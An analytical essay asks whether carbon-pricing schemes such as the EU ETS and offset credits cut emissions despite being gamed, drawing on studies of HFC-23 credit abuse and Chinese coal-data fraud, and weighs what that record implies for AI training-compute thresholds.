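# Whether gamed carbon metrics still cut emissions, and what that implies for AI compute thresholds

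## What is being compared, and what is the argument?

Governments often regulate something hard to observe through a number that is easier to count. Climate regulators want less warming, and they count tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2). Lawmakers want to know which artificial intelligence (AI) models could do serious harm, and several of them count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The number a rule acts on is its metric. Carbon metrics have a two-decade record, much of it of gaming, which means improving the number without making the real improvement it stands for. Compute metrics entered policy only in 2023 and have very little record. The carbon record is an obvious place to look for hints about compute metrics, but the hints seem to conflict.

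### How a tonne of carbon becomes a rule

Under a carbon rule, most plants calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn instead of measuring what leaves the chimney. The operator multiplies the amount of fuel by a standard factor for its carbon content, and an outside verifier checks the calculation.

Under cap-and-trade, the regulator sets a total for a group of emitters and divides it into allowances, which firms can buy and sell. Each allowance permits one tonne of emissions. The best-known example is the European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005, covering about 12,000 installations and almost half of the EU's CO2 emissions. *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) explains that an installation with too few allowances to cover its emissions must buy more by the end of April each year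 or pay a penalty. The penalty was €40 per missing tonne in the first three years and €100 from 2008.

The regulator can auction the initial allowances or give them away. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes the two usual ways of giving them away. Under grandfathering, a firm receives A = γ × H allowances, where H is its past emissions and γ is a fraction below one. Benchmarking bases the allocation on current output and an efficiency standard, such as tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, so a mill cleaner than the standard has allowances to spare.

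The grandfathering formula gives plants a reason to overstate their past emissions. With γ = 0.9, a plant that really emits 100,000 tonnes gets 90,000 allowances and has to cut its emissions by 10,000 tonnes or buy allowances to cover them. If it gets its past emissions recorded as 120,000 tonnes, it receives 108,000 allowances and can sell 8,000 of them without reducing its emissions.

An offset credit is a certificate for one tonne of emissions that a project elsewhere claims to have avoided or removed. The number of credits is roughly the emissions expected without the project (the counterfactual) minus the emissions that occurred. Suppose a forest owner predicts 50,000 tonnes of emissions from logging, emits 10,000 and sells 40,000 credits. If the owner never planned to log more than that, the credits fail the test of additionality because the reduction would have happened without them,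 and a buyer who uses them to justify emitting 40,000 extra tonnes raises total emissions.

Cap-and-trade also needs a counterfactual, but only afterwards, to judge whether the policy worked. Bayer and Aklin quote an earlier study's point that the counterfactual is "not observed and never will be", though some estimates are better than others. Offsets need the estimate from the start, because the metric is calculated from it.

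Official CO2 figures for cars are a third case. A laboratory test measures a car's emissions in grams of CO2 per kilometre, and a manufacturer must keep its fleet average under a limit. The test result is a proxy for emissions on the road.

### How training compute becomes a threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. It is a total rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one NVIDIA A100, an AI chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second.

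For a standard language model nobody needs to time the chips, because a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The six is the sum of two operations per parameter to process a token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. About 190,000 A100s running at full rated speed could do this in a week.

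The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

### Targets and triggers

These compute thresholds differ from most carbon rules, in which the metric is a target that regulators want to bring down. If an allowance costs p, a firm that emits E tonnes and holds A free allowances pays p × (E − A). Every tonne costs the same p, however large or polluting the firm is, so every firm has some reason to emit less.

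A compute threshold triggers extra duties, which apply in full above the line and not at all below it. The EU rule does not require a developer at 4 × 10^25 FLOP to come down to 3 × 10^25, and the developer would gain nothing under the rule by doing so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds in general as a way to determine which entities must comply with which obligations. Heim and Koessler want to use compute as an "initial filter" to select models for notification, testing and risk assessment. The results of that scrutiny, not the FLOP count, would then determine which safeguards a model needs.

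So a trigger produces no safety by itself. If firms meet half of a carbon target by gaming it, the other half of the cut may still be real. But a developer that gets a risky model under a compute threshold escapes all the extra duties, and the model becomes a false negative, a risky case that the test fails to flag. The cheaper the duties are, though, the less a developer gains by dodging them.

### Goodhart's law, and three things that people call gaming

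The standard warning about metrics is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," leaves open how bad the results get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing more for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, and in particular on how common very large discrepancies are. If they are rare, an excellent score still mostly reflects real improvement, but if they are common enough (a "long tail"), the best scores tend to come from cases where the measure has diverged from the goal. This suggests that an offset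 baseline, which can be wrong by its entire amount, would cause more trouble than a fuel bill.

Complaints about gaming also run together several different failures.

One is a lax limit. Bayer and Aklin write that governments in the early EU ETS tended to issue too many allowances in order to shield their industries. Strictly speaking, this is not gaming, since the cap would require few cuts even if every reported tonne were accurate. The compute equivalent is a threshold so high that hardly any model reaches it, which Hooker (2024) calls "decorative" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*.

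A legal loophole is a different problem because the number is correct under the rule's own flawed definition. The revoked US order had a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker points out that a developer could keep such data just under half of the training mix and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Ambiguity about what to count has a similar effect. An essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that compute, unlike carbon, had no accounting standards. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two earlier sets of open guidelines, one of them from an industry body.

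Metrics can also be gamed with false data. According to Bayer and Aklin, the lack of reliable baseline figures at the start of the EU ETS encouraged emitters to inflate their emissions. Those that did so only on paper were using the grandfathering trick from the example above. A developer that understated the compute used in a training run would also be falsifying data, but downward.

Distinguishing these problems matters because they need different fixes. A regulator can fix a lax limit by lowering the cap, without changing how emissions are measured. A loophole needs a new definition, and false data needs auditors and penalties. So a carbon market's recovery from having too many allowances is weak evidence that a rule can still work despite loopholes or fraud.

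### The two arguments

Several authors have compared compute with carbon. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, comes nearest to the hopeful argument. In Christoph's account, the EU market had too many permits, prices crashed and critics dismissed it, but regulators tightened the cap and emissions in the scheme are now down by roughly 47%. Christoph concludes that regulators should issue tradable compute permits and require fewer of them from developers that show stronger safeguards. Christoph also concedes that "Compute is not harm" and that developers might split their workloads to stay under a threshold.

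Bornstein and Bedi also want cap-and-trade for AI computation, though for efficiency rather than safety. The 2026 paper *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* quotes Larsen and colleagues' "Plan A" scenario, in which countries cap the production of computing hardware and robots and auction permits. A commentary, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes the scenario's American cap for 2032 as 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion high-end AI chips. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* makes a broader comparison between the uncertain catastrophes of climate change and AI.

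All three permit schemes would turn compute into a target. No one appears to have published the full argument from gamed carbon metrics to thresholds that only trigger scrutiny, so the version here puts it together from parts. The last part comes from *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which holds that a duty merely to register large models has little downside compared with doing nothing, even if compute is a poor proxy for risk. The hopeful argument then runs:

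1. Firms and governments gamed carbon metrics.
2. Emissions fell anyway, and fell further than they would have without the rules.
3. So a rule can do real good through a metric that people game.
4. Training compute is a metric of this kind, crude but cheap to count and connected to risk.
5. So crude compute thresholds are worth having.

The pessimistic argument also needs assembling. Hooker supplies the AI half, applying Goodhart's law to FLOP counts and predicting false negatives as small models improve. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adds that developers may game the threshold instead of dealing with the risks (Cohere sells language models, so it has a stake in the matter). With the carbon record added, it runs:

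1. Once a rule acts on a metric, the people it binds look for ways to move the number without moving the thing behind it.
2. With some carbon metrics they succeeded so well that the number lost most of its meaning, while others went on trusting it.
3. Training compute is further from harm than a tonne of CO2 is from warming.
4. So compute thresholds will miss risky models, and people will take those models to be safe.
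5. So a compute threshold may be worse than none.

Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favour well-designed thresholds, some would avoid them and some would accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

### Where the arguments could break

The second hopeful premise is about what caused the fall in emissions. Christoph's 47% is the total fall, whatever the cause. Bayer and Aklin estimate what emissions would have been without the market, and find that it cut them by about 11.5% in the sectors it covered between 2008 and 2016, which is a real effect but much smaller than 47%.

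The third step is only that a gamed metric *can* work, and a single success is enough to establish that. Applying this to compute requires knowing what protected the carbon metrics that still worked but was missing from those that failed, which kind of gaming it protected them from, and whether compute has the same protection. Moving from a carbon target to a compute trigger also needs its own evidence, because cutting emissions is the goal of climate policy, whereas flagging more models helps only if someone examines them properly.

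The pessimistic case depends heavily on how well compute separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The simplest worry about gaming is that a developer will train with less compute to stay under the threshold. Heim and Koessler have a good reply. They argue that the resulting model will generally be less capable, and so less risky. This reply weakens as better methods achieve the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler expect that shift to be gradual, but Hooker thinks it is already fast.

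The false-assurance argument is a claim about how people behave. Hooker's false negatives show that a threshold can miss a risky model, but not that anyone became less careful as a result. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* compares registration with inaction, and against that baseline a missed model gets no less scrutiny than before. To show that a threshold does harm, the pessimist has to identify a precaution that regulators, developers or users would have taken but dropped because the model fell below the threshold.

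## Did the EU carbon market and other flawed schemes cut emissions?

The hopeful argument depends on a case in which people gamed a carbon metric and emissions still fell more than they otherwise would have. The EU ETS is the obvious candidate because it has had surplus allowances, windfall profits, tax fraud and doubtful imported credits, and economists have estimated its effect on emissions in at least a dozen studies.

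### The flaws

*The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) traces the first surplus of allowances to caps that governments set without verified data. The first verified count, in spring 2006, put 2005 emissions about 4% below that year's allowances, and the allowance price roughly halved within days. Firms could not carry allowances from the 2005–2007 trial phase into the next phase, so spare allowances were worthless by December 2007.

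Part of that surplus may have come from real cuts in emissions, since a plant that emits less also has allowances left over. Bayer and Aklin cite an early estimate that the market cut emissions by 50 to 100 million tonnes a year in 2005 and 2006.

The second phase, from 2008 to 2012, had a tighter cap, but the recession reduced industrial output and the need for allowances. Support for wind and solar power reduced the need further. Firms could also meet their obligations with offset credits from projects abroad, many of doubtful quality, and they handed in more than a billion of these in five years. By 2013 the market had about 2 billion spare allowances, more than the plants it covered emitted in a year. An allowance cost less than €10 from January 2012 to January 2018.

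Power companies profited from the early rules, which gave them free allowances. A generator that burned coal used up allowances it could have sold, so it added the lost revenue to its electricity price, and customers paid for allowances the company had received for free. Point Carbon, a market-analysis firm, estimated in a 2008 report for the environmental group WWF that generators in five countries would gain between €23 billion and €71 billion this way from 2008 to 2012.

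Criminals also used allowances to commit tax fraud. They bought them from another EU country free of value-added tax, sold them at home with the tax added, and disappeared before paying it to the government. In December 2009 Europol, the EU's police agency, put the losses at about €5 billion over 18 months and said that fraud accounted for up to 90% of trading in some countries.

The windfalls and the tax fraud cost consumers and taxpayers a lot of money, but they created no extra allowances and so let no one emit more. Inflated baselines, generous caps and imported credits did loosen the limit on emissions, so the surplus matters much more than the fraud in judging whether the market worked.

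### The repairs

Regulators dealt with the surplus in stages. From 2013 the cap fell by a fixed amount each year, about 1.7% of 2010 emissions, and most power plants had to buy their allowances at auction. The European Commission then postponed auctioning 900 million allowances. Bayer and Aklin credit this delay with raising the price from about €5 to about €20 by late 2018, though by then traders also knew that a bigger reform was coming.

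The bigger reform was the Market Stability Reserve, which has automatically adjusted the supply of allowances since 2019. When the number of unused allowances in circulation is well above an upper threshold, the reserve takes in 24% of that number over a year by shrinking the auctions. With 1.5 billion in circulation, for example, governments auction 360 million fewer. When the number drops below a lower threshold, the reserve puts allowances back on the market.

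Since 2023, the EU has also permanently cancelled allowances in the reserve above a certain limit. The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026) puts the total removed so far at more than 3 billion, about three years of the market's emissions at the current rate.

This cancellation affects how much the earlier cuts reduced total emissions. Under a fixed cap, when one plant emits a tonne less, another plant can use the spare allowance later. Suppose a German coal plant closes in 2015 and its allowances stay in the market. If a Polish plant uses them in 2025, total emissions over the decade are the same as if the German plant had kept running. An economist who looked only at the years up to 2016 would still count the closure as a cut. Cancelling the spare allowances makes such a cut permanent. It also undoes some of the damage from the imported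 credits, which had added to the same surplus.

The cap now falls much faster than it did at first. It drops each year by 4.3% of the baseline from 2024 to 2027 and by 4.4% from 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026).

### Estimating emissions without the market

Bogachev and Venmans calculate that emissions covered by the market fell by 50% between 2005 and 2024, while emissions in the rest of the EU economy fell by 17%. The market may not have caused the whole difference. The financial crisis or competition from China might have shrunk heavy industry anyway, without much effect on emissions from cars or farms.

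Bayer and Aklin do use the sectors outside the market for comparison, but with a statistical adjustment called generalised synthetic control. They fit a model that links emissions in those sectors to GDP and to unobserved shocks that hit several countries at once. They then use data from before the market began to estimate how strongly each country's covered sectors respond to the same shocks, and predict what those sectors would have emitted without the market. Actual emissions for 2008–2016 were about 1.2 billion tonnes below the prediction, which is 3.8% of all EU emissions in those years and 7.5% of the emissions the market covered. Their better-known estimate of 11.5% is higher, probably because it averages across countries, giving small ones as much weight as large ones.

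The researchers also tested whether the method would detect false effects. They applied it to transport, which the market did not cover, and found no fall in emissions. They then moved the market's assumed starting date by up to five years in either direction, and the effect did not reappear at the false dates.

Other economists compare individual plants. Only plants above a certain capacity have to join the market, so slightly smaller ones in the same country can serve as a control group. Economists then compare the change in emissions in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose emissions fall to 70% of their earlier level at plants in the market and to 85% at similar plants outside it. Dividing 0.70 by 0.85 gives about 0.82, so the market's estimated effect is an 18% cut.

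The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* summarises a study of this kind by Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, who matched installations in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Bogachev and Venmans use a larger sample from the same four countries, with data up to 2023. Colmer, Martin, Muûls and Wagner (2025), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, compare French manufacturing firms inside the carbon market with those outside it.

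Power stations need a different method, because nearly all the large ones are in the market and few comparable ones are outside it. Eslahi, Creti and Sanin (2025), in *Mission Accomplished?*, therefore use no control group. They train a model on monthly power-sector emissions from the years before each phase, using electricity demand, temperature, world fuel prices, indices of wind and solar power and a count of national climate policies as predictors. They then enter the actual values of these predictors during the phase and compare the predicted emissions with the real ones.

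| Study | Sample | Estimated effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer and Aklin | Covered sectors in 25 EU countries | 2008–2016: −11.5% |
| OECD | 408 installations in four countries | 2005–2007: −6%; 2008–2012: −15% |
| Colmer and colleagues | French manufacturing firms | −14% to −16% |
| Bogachev and Venmans | 1,973 installations in four countries | 2008–2012: −12%; 2013–2020: −18%; 2021–2023: −41% |
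| Eslahi and colleagues | Power sector in 24 countries | 2005–2007: no clear effect; 2008–2012: −12%; 2013–2020: −19% |

(Bogachev and Venmans, in their survey of earlier work, list the French result as 8–12%.)

The estimates for the second phase are close together, but they are less independent than they look, because the OECD study and the one by Bogachev and Venmans share an author, four countries and much of their data. The OECD study's estimate for the whole of 2005–2012, a cut of 10%, has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so it is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual tests. Bogachev and Venmans also cite one study that found no reduction in Lithuania up to 2010 and another that found none in the UK up to 2012. A Norwegian study found a cut of 30%, but on a small sample.

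### Recession, renewables, relocation and bad data

The recession is the most obvious alternative explanation for the fall in emissions after 2008. Bayer and Aklin control for GDP, but as Bogachev and Venmans point out, steel and cement output usually falls further than GDP in a recession, so the method could still credit the market with some cuts that the recession caused. The plant-level studies largely avoid this problem because a recession also affects the smaller plants outside the market that they use for comparison.

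Renewable subsidies are harder to rule out. Wind and solar power displaces coal and gas plants, which the market covers, but has little effect on sectors outside it. Bayer and Aklin got similar results when they added renewable electricity to their model. Eslahi and colleagues include one index for wind power and another for solar. Each index multiplies a country's *share* of total output by how close to full capacity its turbines or panels are running. If every country doubled its number of turbines, the wind index would not change. The model's estimate of the carbon market's effect may therefore include cuts that came from building more wind and solar farms.

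Eslahi and colleagues acknowledge a fault in the same study's policy index, which counts national policies without regard to their strength. When they tried another policy database, the estimated cut for 2013–2020 fell from 19% to 15%, and the estimate for 2008–2012 became too uncertain to use.

If a steelmaker moves production to a country without a carbon price, emissions fall in the EU but may not fall globally, so relocation would make the market look better for the climate than it was. Bayer and Aklin therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the global effect. They doubt that relocation explains most of the estimated reduction, because power generation cannot easily move abroad and its emissions fell about as steeply as those of the other industries they examined. Colmer and colleagues found no evidence that French firms had outsourced their emissions. In the OECD study, regulated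 firms' revenues rose by 7–18% compared with similar unregulated firms, which suggests that they were not moving production abroad, although free allowances probably explain part of the gain in the power sector.

Another bias also makes the estimates too low. The studies compare the market with sectors and plants outside it, which had climate policies of their own, increasingly so after 2015. The estimates therefore measure how much more the market cut emissions than those policies did, and its effect compared with no regulation would be larger.

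If the carbon market had only led firms to under-report their emissions, it would still look effective in a study that relied on their reports. Bogachev and Venmans take their data from national pollution registers, which plants fill in themselves. These figures correlate almost perfectly (0.989) with the audited ones from the carbon market, but the same plants supply both, so the agreement is weak evidence that they report honestly. The power-sector study by Eslahi and colleagues is more reassuring because it uses an outside database that estimates emissions from public statistics, and it still finds a substantial fall.

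The estimate of 41% for 2021–2023 deserves more caution than the others. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 21% to 57%. The period also includes the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Bogachev and Venmans allow for energy shocks that differ between countries, but larger plants may have reacted more sharply to expensive gas than the smaller plants in the control group. Their sample also leans towards small plants. Before 2008, the average market plant in the sample emitted 38,000 tonnes a year, against 140,000 for all the market plants in their data. But the largest quarter of plants in the sample made bigger cuts than the others, so the figure for the whole market could be higher. Carbon Cap Management, an investment firm that deals in carbon allowances, funded the work.

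The percentages in the same paper are safer to rely on than its conversion into tonnes, which is inconsistent. Bogachev and Venmans give a total saving of about 4 billion tonnes for 2008–2023, but also roughly 800 million tonnes a year for the period with the 41% cut. Those three years would account for 2.4 billion tonnes, leaving 1.6 billion for the thirteen earlier years, which is too little given cuts of 12% and 18%.

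If the market as a whole cut emissions by about 41%, it caused most of the fall since 2005. Emissions are at 50% of their 2005 level. Without the market, they would be at about 85% (50 ÷ 0.59), a fall of only about 15%, which is close to the 17% fall in the rest of the economy. But that conclusion depends on one study of mostly small plants. The evidence for a cut of about 10–15% in the second phase is much better.

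### Why a cheap allowance might still work

Bayer and Aklin argue that a low price in the EU ETS can be a sign of success, though critics long took it as proof that the scheme was failing. The price may be low because governments issued too many allowances, or because firms cut their emissions and so need fewer of them.

They also argue that firms plan for the carbon price they expect in later years. A coal plant can run for 40 years, so an investor deciding in 2012 whether to build one should care more about the carbon price in 2030 than about the price at the time. EU law made it unlikely that the market would disappear, and the EU's long-term climate targets pointed to a tighter cap.

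This explanation is hard to reconcile with the low price, because firms have been able to save allowances for later since 2008. If traders had firmly expected a high price, they would have bought cheap allowances and kept them, which would have raised the price at once. An allowance that will sell for €40 in ten years is worth about €15 today to someone who wants a return of 10% a year, because 40 ÷ 1.1^10 ≈ 15.4. A price of €5 or €10 suggests that most traders doubted the cap would tighten that much, or wanted a far higher return for the political risk. Expectations could still have led firms to cut emissions if they were more confident than the average trader, or more afraid of owning a coal plant they could not afford to run. Bayer and Aklin claim only that *some* firms have to believe in the future of the market.

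Research on innovation gives this modest version some support. The British study found no cut in emissions by 2012, but regulated firms raised their spending on research and development by 20–30% and produced 100 to 150 additional low-carbon patents, as firms would if they were preparing for a price that had not yet arrived. The trial phase is also consistent with this version. Its allowances expired worthless in 2007, and the studies find little or no effect on emissions in those years, though firms also had very little time to change anything.

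But the current price mattered too. Bogachev and Venmans cite a study which found that in 2017–2019, when the allowance price rose sharply, firms with relatively few free allowances cut their emissions by 7% more than firms with generous allocations. The market's estimated effect also grew with each phase, as the cap tightened. And Bayer and Aklin say they cannot rule out that some of the cuts made when allowances were cheap were easy ones that hardly needed a carbon price.

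In the OECD study, plants with more free allowances than they needed made no significant cuts. Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors estimate that halving the free allocation would have raised the average cut from 10% to around 25%. In theory, a surplus should make no difference, because every tonne has the same price and a plant can sell the allowances it saves. Perhaps managers react more strongly to a bill than to a missed sale.

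If the OECD study is right, operators that gamed their baselines in 2005 by exaggerating past emissions not only gained allowances to sell but also lost much of their incentive to cut. The market as a whole still reduced emissions, but mainly at plants that had not received too many allowances.

### Carbon prices elsewhere

Carbon pricing has cut emissions in most of the schemes studied, so the EU result is probably not a fluke of European politics. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) collected 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes. Each study compared real emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the scheme. The review found cuts of 5% to 21%, depending on the scheme, and at least 17 of the 21 schemes had reduced emissions.

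They then corrected for publication bias. Studies that find a clear effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, so an average of published results tends to be too high. After the correction, the range was 4–15%. Most of the schemes had low prices, so the EU ETS is not unusual in having cut emissions while allowances were cheap.

Green's review of 37 studies, *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* (2021), is much less favorable. It concludes that carbon pricing generally cuts emissions by between 0% and 2% a year, and that trading schemes do worse than taxes. For the EU ETS, the range was 0–1.5% a year.

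Much of the apparent conflict comes from the units. Green gives a rate per year, while Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues give the difference from the counterfactual over the whole period a study covers. An extra cut of 1% every year adds up to nearly 10% after ten years, and 2% a year adds up to 18%. Those totals fall within or near the range in the meta-analysis.

Some of the remaining difference between the reviews comes from which results they include. The range of 5–21% covers only schemes with a statistically significant cut, so it could hardly have started at zero, whereas Green's range includes studies that found no effect. The reviews also have different standards of success. A cut of 10% after a decade is worthwhile compared with doing nothing, but it amounts to only about 1% a year, which is small compared with an EU cap that now falls by more than 4% of its baseline every year,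 so Green's disappointment is reasonable. Neither review supports the view that flawed carbon prices do nothing, or that a weak one can be relied on to bring emissions close to zero.

### Falsified coal data in China

None of the European flaws depended on plants lying about their current emissions on a large scale, but China has had a scandal of that kind. Its national carbon market opened in 2021 with about 2,200 power companies. Plants there also calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn. They could have the carbon content of their coal tested or use a default value, which the government had set high to encourage testing.

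The high default also made it profitable to fake the tests. A plant that replaced the default with a forged result one fifth lower reduced its reported emissions by one fifth while burning the same coal. It then needed fewer allowances or had some to sell. Plants and officials relied on consulting and testing firms for accurate figures, but in March 2022 China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment accused four such firms of misconduct that included tampering with coal samples and fabricating reports.

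The ministry lowered the default by about 8% later in 2022, which reduced the gain from forgery. It also required plants to submit their data monthly. National regulations that took effect in May 2024 introduced fines of up to ten times the illegal profit. The Chinese studies in the meta-analysis mostly concern regional pilot markets that started years earlier, so the scandal does not directly undermine them. But any evaluation that relied on the forged reports would count the forgeries as emission cuts.

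### Emissions and reform in 2026

Emissions covered by the EU carbon market are still falling, but the decline slowed in 2025. They fell by 6.5% in 2024, to about 1.03 billion tonnes, according to *German emissions nearly halved in 20 years of trading*, from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* reported that the first official count for 2025 showed a further fall of only 1.3%. The European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026*, from November 2026, puts the 2025 fall at 2%. By either figure, emissions are down by about half since 2005, and the target is a 62% cut by 2030.

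Allowances are no longer cheap. Analysts at S&P Global expected them to cost around €70 in the middle of 2026. That price gives industry a strong reason to lobby for relief, and the Commission's July 2026 reform proposal offers some. The cap would fall by 3.7% of the baseline a year from 2031 and by 1.7% from 2036. Companies would keep their free allowances for longer, and the Market Stability Reserve would take in 12% of the surplus a year instead of 24%.

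If the baseline stays the same, continuing to cut the cap by 4.4% a year would remove 44% of the baseline between 2031 and 2040, enough to bring the cap to about zero. The Commission's proposal would remove only 27%. The European Parliament's environment committee prefers to make the cuts in four stages, and the rates in EUbusiness' *MEPs want compromise on EU plan for carbon market after 2030* (2026) add up to about 30%.

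Imported credits may return as well. The Commission would let companies use up to 260 million of them between 2036 and 2040, and the committee wants to lower the limit to 140 million. Both figures are far below the billion or more that firms used in the second phase. The committee adopted its position by 54 votes to 31, and the full Parliament was due to vote later in December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030*, 8 December 2026).

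A separate change to the reserve is further along. On 24 November the Parliament backed a deal with the member states to raise the reserve's limit from 400 million to 700 million allowances, according to *Un prag mai ridicat pentru anularea certificatelor din rezerva ETS* by the automated vote tracker Votemap. Allowances above the limit lapse, so the reserve could then keep 300 million more for possible release.

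Earlier reforms mostly made the market stricter, and Bayer and Aklin's explanation of how it cut emissions at a low price depends on firms expecting it to keep getting stricter. The cap would still fall by 1.7% a year, but firms would have seen governments slow its decline once the price became a burden.

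## When did gaming empty offset credits of meaning?

The foreign credits that loosened the EU's cap came from two schemes under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) credited projects in developing countries, and Joint Implementation (JI) credited projects in countries with their own emission targets, mainly Russia and Ukraine. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) counts 3.3 billion credits from the two schemes, 63% of the total. Independent programmes such as Verra and the Gold Standard issued the rest.

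### How a project earns credits

The developer first writes a project plan, which sets out a calculation method, uses it to estimate the baseline (what emissions would be without the project), and explains why the project needs the money from credits. An auditor reviews the plan and the scheme registers the project. Once the project is running, the developer monitors and reports its emissions, an auditor checks the report, and the scheme issues the credits. The scheme subtracts from the baseline both the project's own emissions and leakage, which is emissions that the project pushes elsewhere, for example when loggers move to the next forest.

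A developer with a higher baseline has more credits to sell. The buyer has little reason to object, because a doubtful credit covers a tonne of emissions just as well as a good one, and a larger supply makes credits cheaper. That leaves the auditor to check the baseline, but in JI the developer chose and paid the auditor. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes this as a possible conflict of interest.

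Probst and colleagues measure how much of a credit is real with what they call the offset achievement ratio:

ratio = (A × I) ÷ C

C is the number of credits issued, I is the reduction measured against a realistic baseline, and A is the share of that reduction, from 0 to 1, that would not have happened without credits. Suppose a project receives 100,000 credits but would have received 60,000 under a realistic baseline, and half of the work would have gone ahead without credits. The ratio A × I ÷ C is then 0.5 × 60,000 ÷ 100,000, or 30%.

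### A waste gas worth more than the product

The most notorious credits came from factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. Making 100 kg of HCFC-22 also produces 1.5 to 4 kg of a waste gas, HFC-23. The Kyoto rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of CO2, so a factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned.

Wara (2008), in *The CDM*, calculated what a factory earned from one kilogram of refrigerant. At a waste rate of 3%, making it also produced 0.03 kg of HFC-23, which counts as 351 kg of CO2. Destroying that gas cost about 9 cents and earned 0.351 credits, worth €3.51 at €10 a credit. The refrigerant itself sold for about €1.60 wholesale, so the factory earned more than twice as much from its waste as from its product.

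Nineteen plants joined, nearly the whole industry in the developing world. They expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth about €820 million at €10 each. Wara estimated that destroying all the developing world's HFC-23 would cost about $31 million a year. Manufacturers in rich countries had mostly been destroying theirs voluntarily. China's government took 65% of its plants' credit revenue in tax, and would have lost that income if it had ordered the plants to destroy the gas.

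A plant could earn more credits by making more refrigerant or by running the process so that it produced more waste. The CDM's board foresaw both, so it admitted only plants that were already operating and capped the output that could earn credits at the plant's highest level in the baseline years, which ended in 2004. It also capped the waste rate at 3% or the plant's lowest rate in those years, whichever was lower.

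These limits gave plants a reason to raise their figures before the baseline period closed. Wara found that output at the participating plants grew by 50% between 2002 and 2004, more than the 33% analysts had predicted. But Wara concluded that public data could not show whether the plants were responding to credits or to demand. Wara also thought it suspicious that their average waste rate was 2.99%, just under the 3% limit. This is weak evidence of gaming, because the board had chosen that limit as a rough average of what such plants reported.

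The later monitoring reports are much harder to explain innocently. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) drew on 163 of them. Waste rates had varied widely before crediting, but 11 of the 17 plants that had received credits now ran at or just above the rate that earned them the most. When two plants used up their yearly quota early and kept producing for a while without being able to earn credits, their waste rates dropped sharply, in one case to 1.1%. A third plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its quota, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

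Not every plant did this. Three sometimes let their waste rates fall below the limit, and two produced less refrigerant than they could have earned credits for.

The CDM's board suspended the method in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), and later reduced the maximum waste rate to 1%. Most plants never used the revised method because demand for their credits had disappeared. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred HFC-23 credits from the EU carbon market, their biggest market, from 2013, though firms could use older credits for their 2012 emissions until the end of April 2013. The European Commission objected that the high returns encouraged plants to keep making HCFC-22, which also damages the ozone layer, at the highest level that earned credits. It added that the countries concerned could afford such cheap cuts themselves.

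### What happened when Russia dropped the limits

Two Russian chemical sites provide something close to an experiment. Both earned JI credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even stronger greenhouse gas. Two of their three projects at first followed the CDM method with its limits, but in June 2011 these two dropped the limits and backdated the change to January 2010.

Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, found that the sites produced unprecedented levels of waste gas as soon as producing more earned them more credits. The increase came mainly from higher waste rates, with little change in output. They estimate that the sites received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of those issued for the periods without limits.

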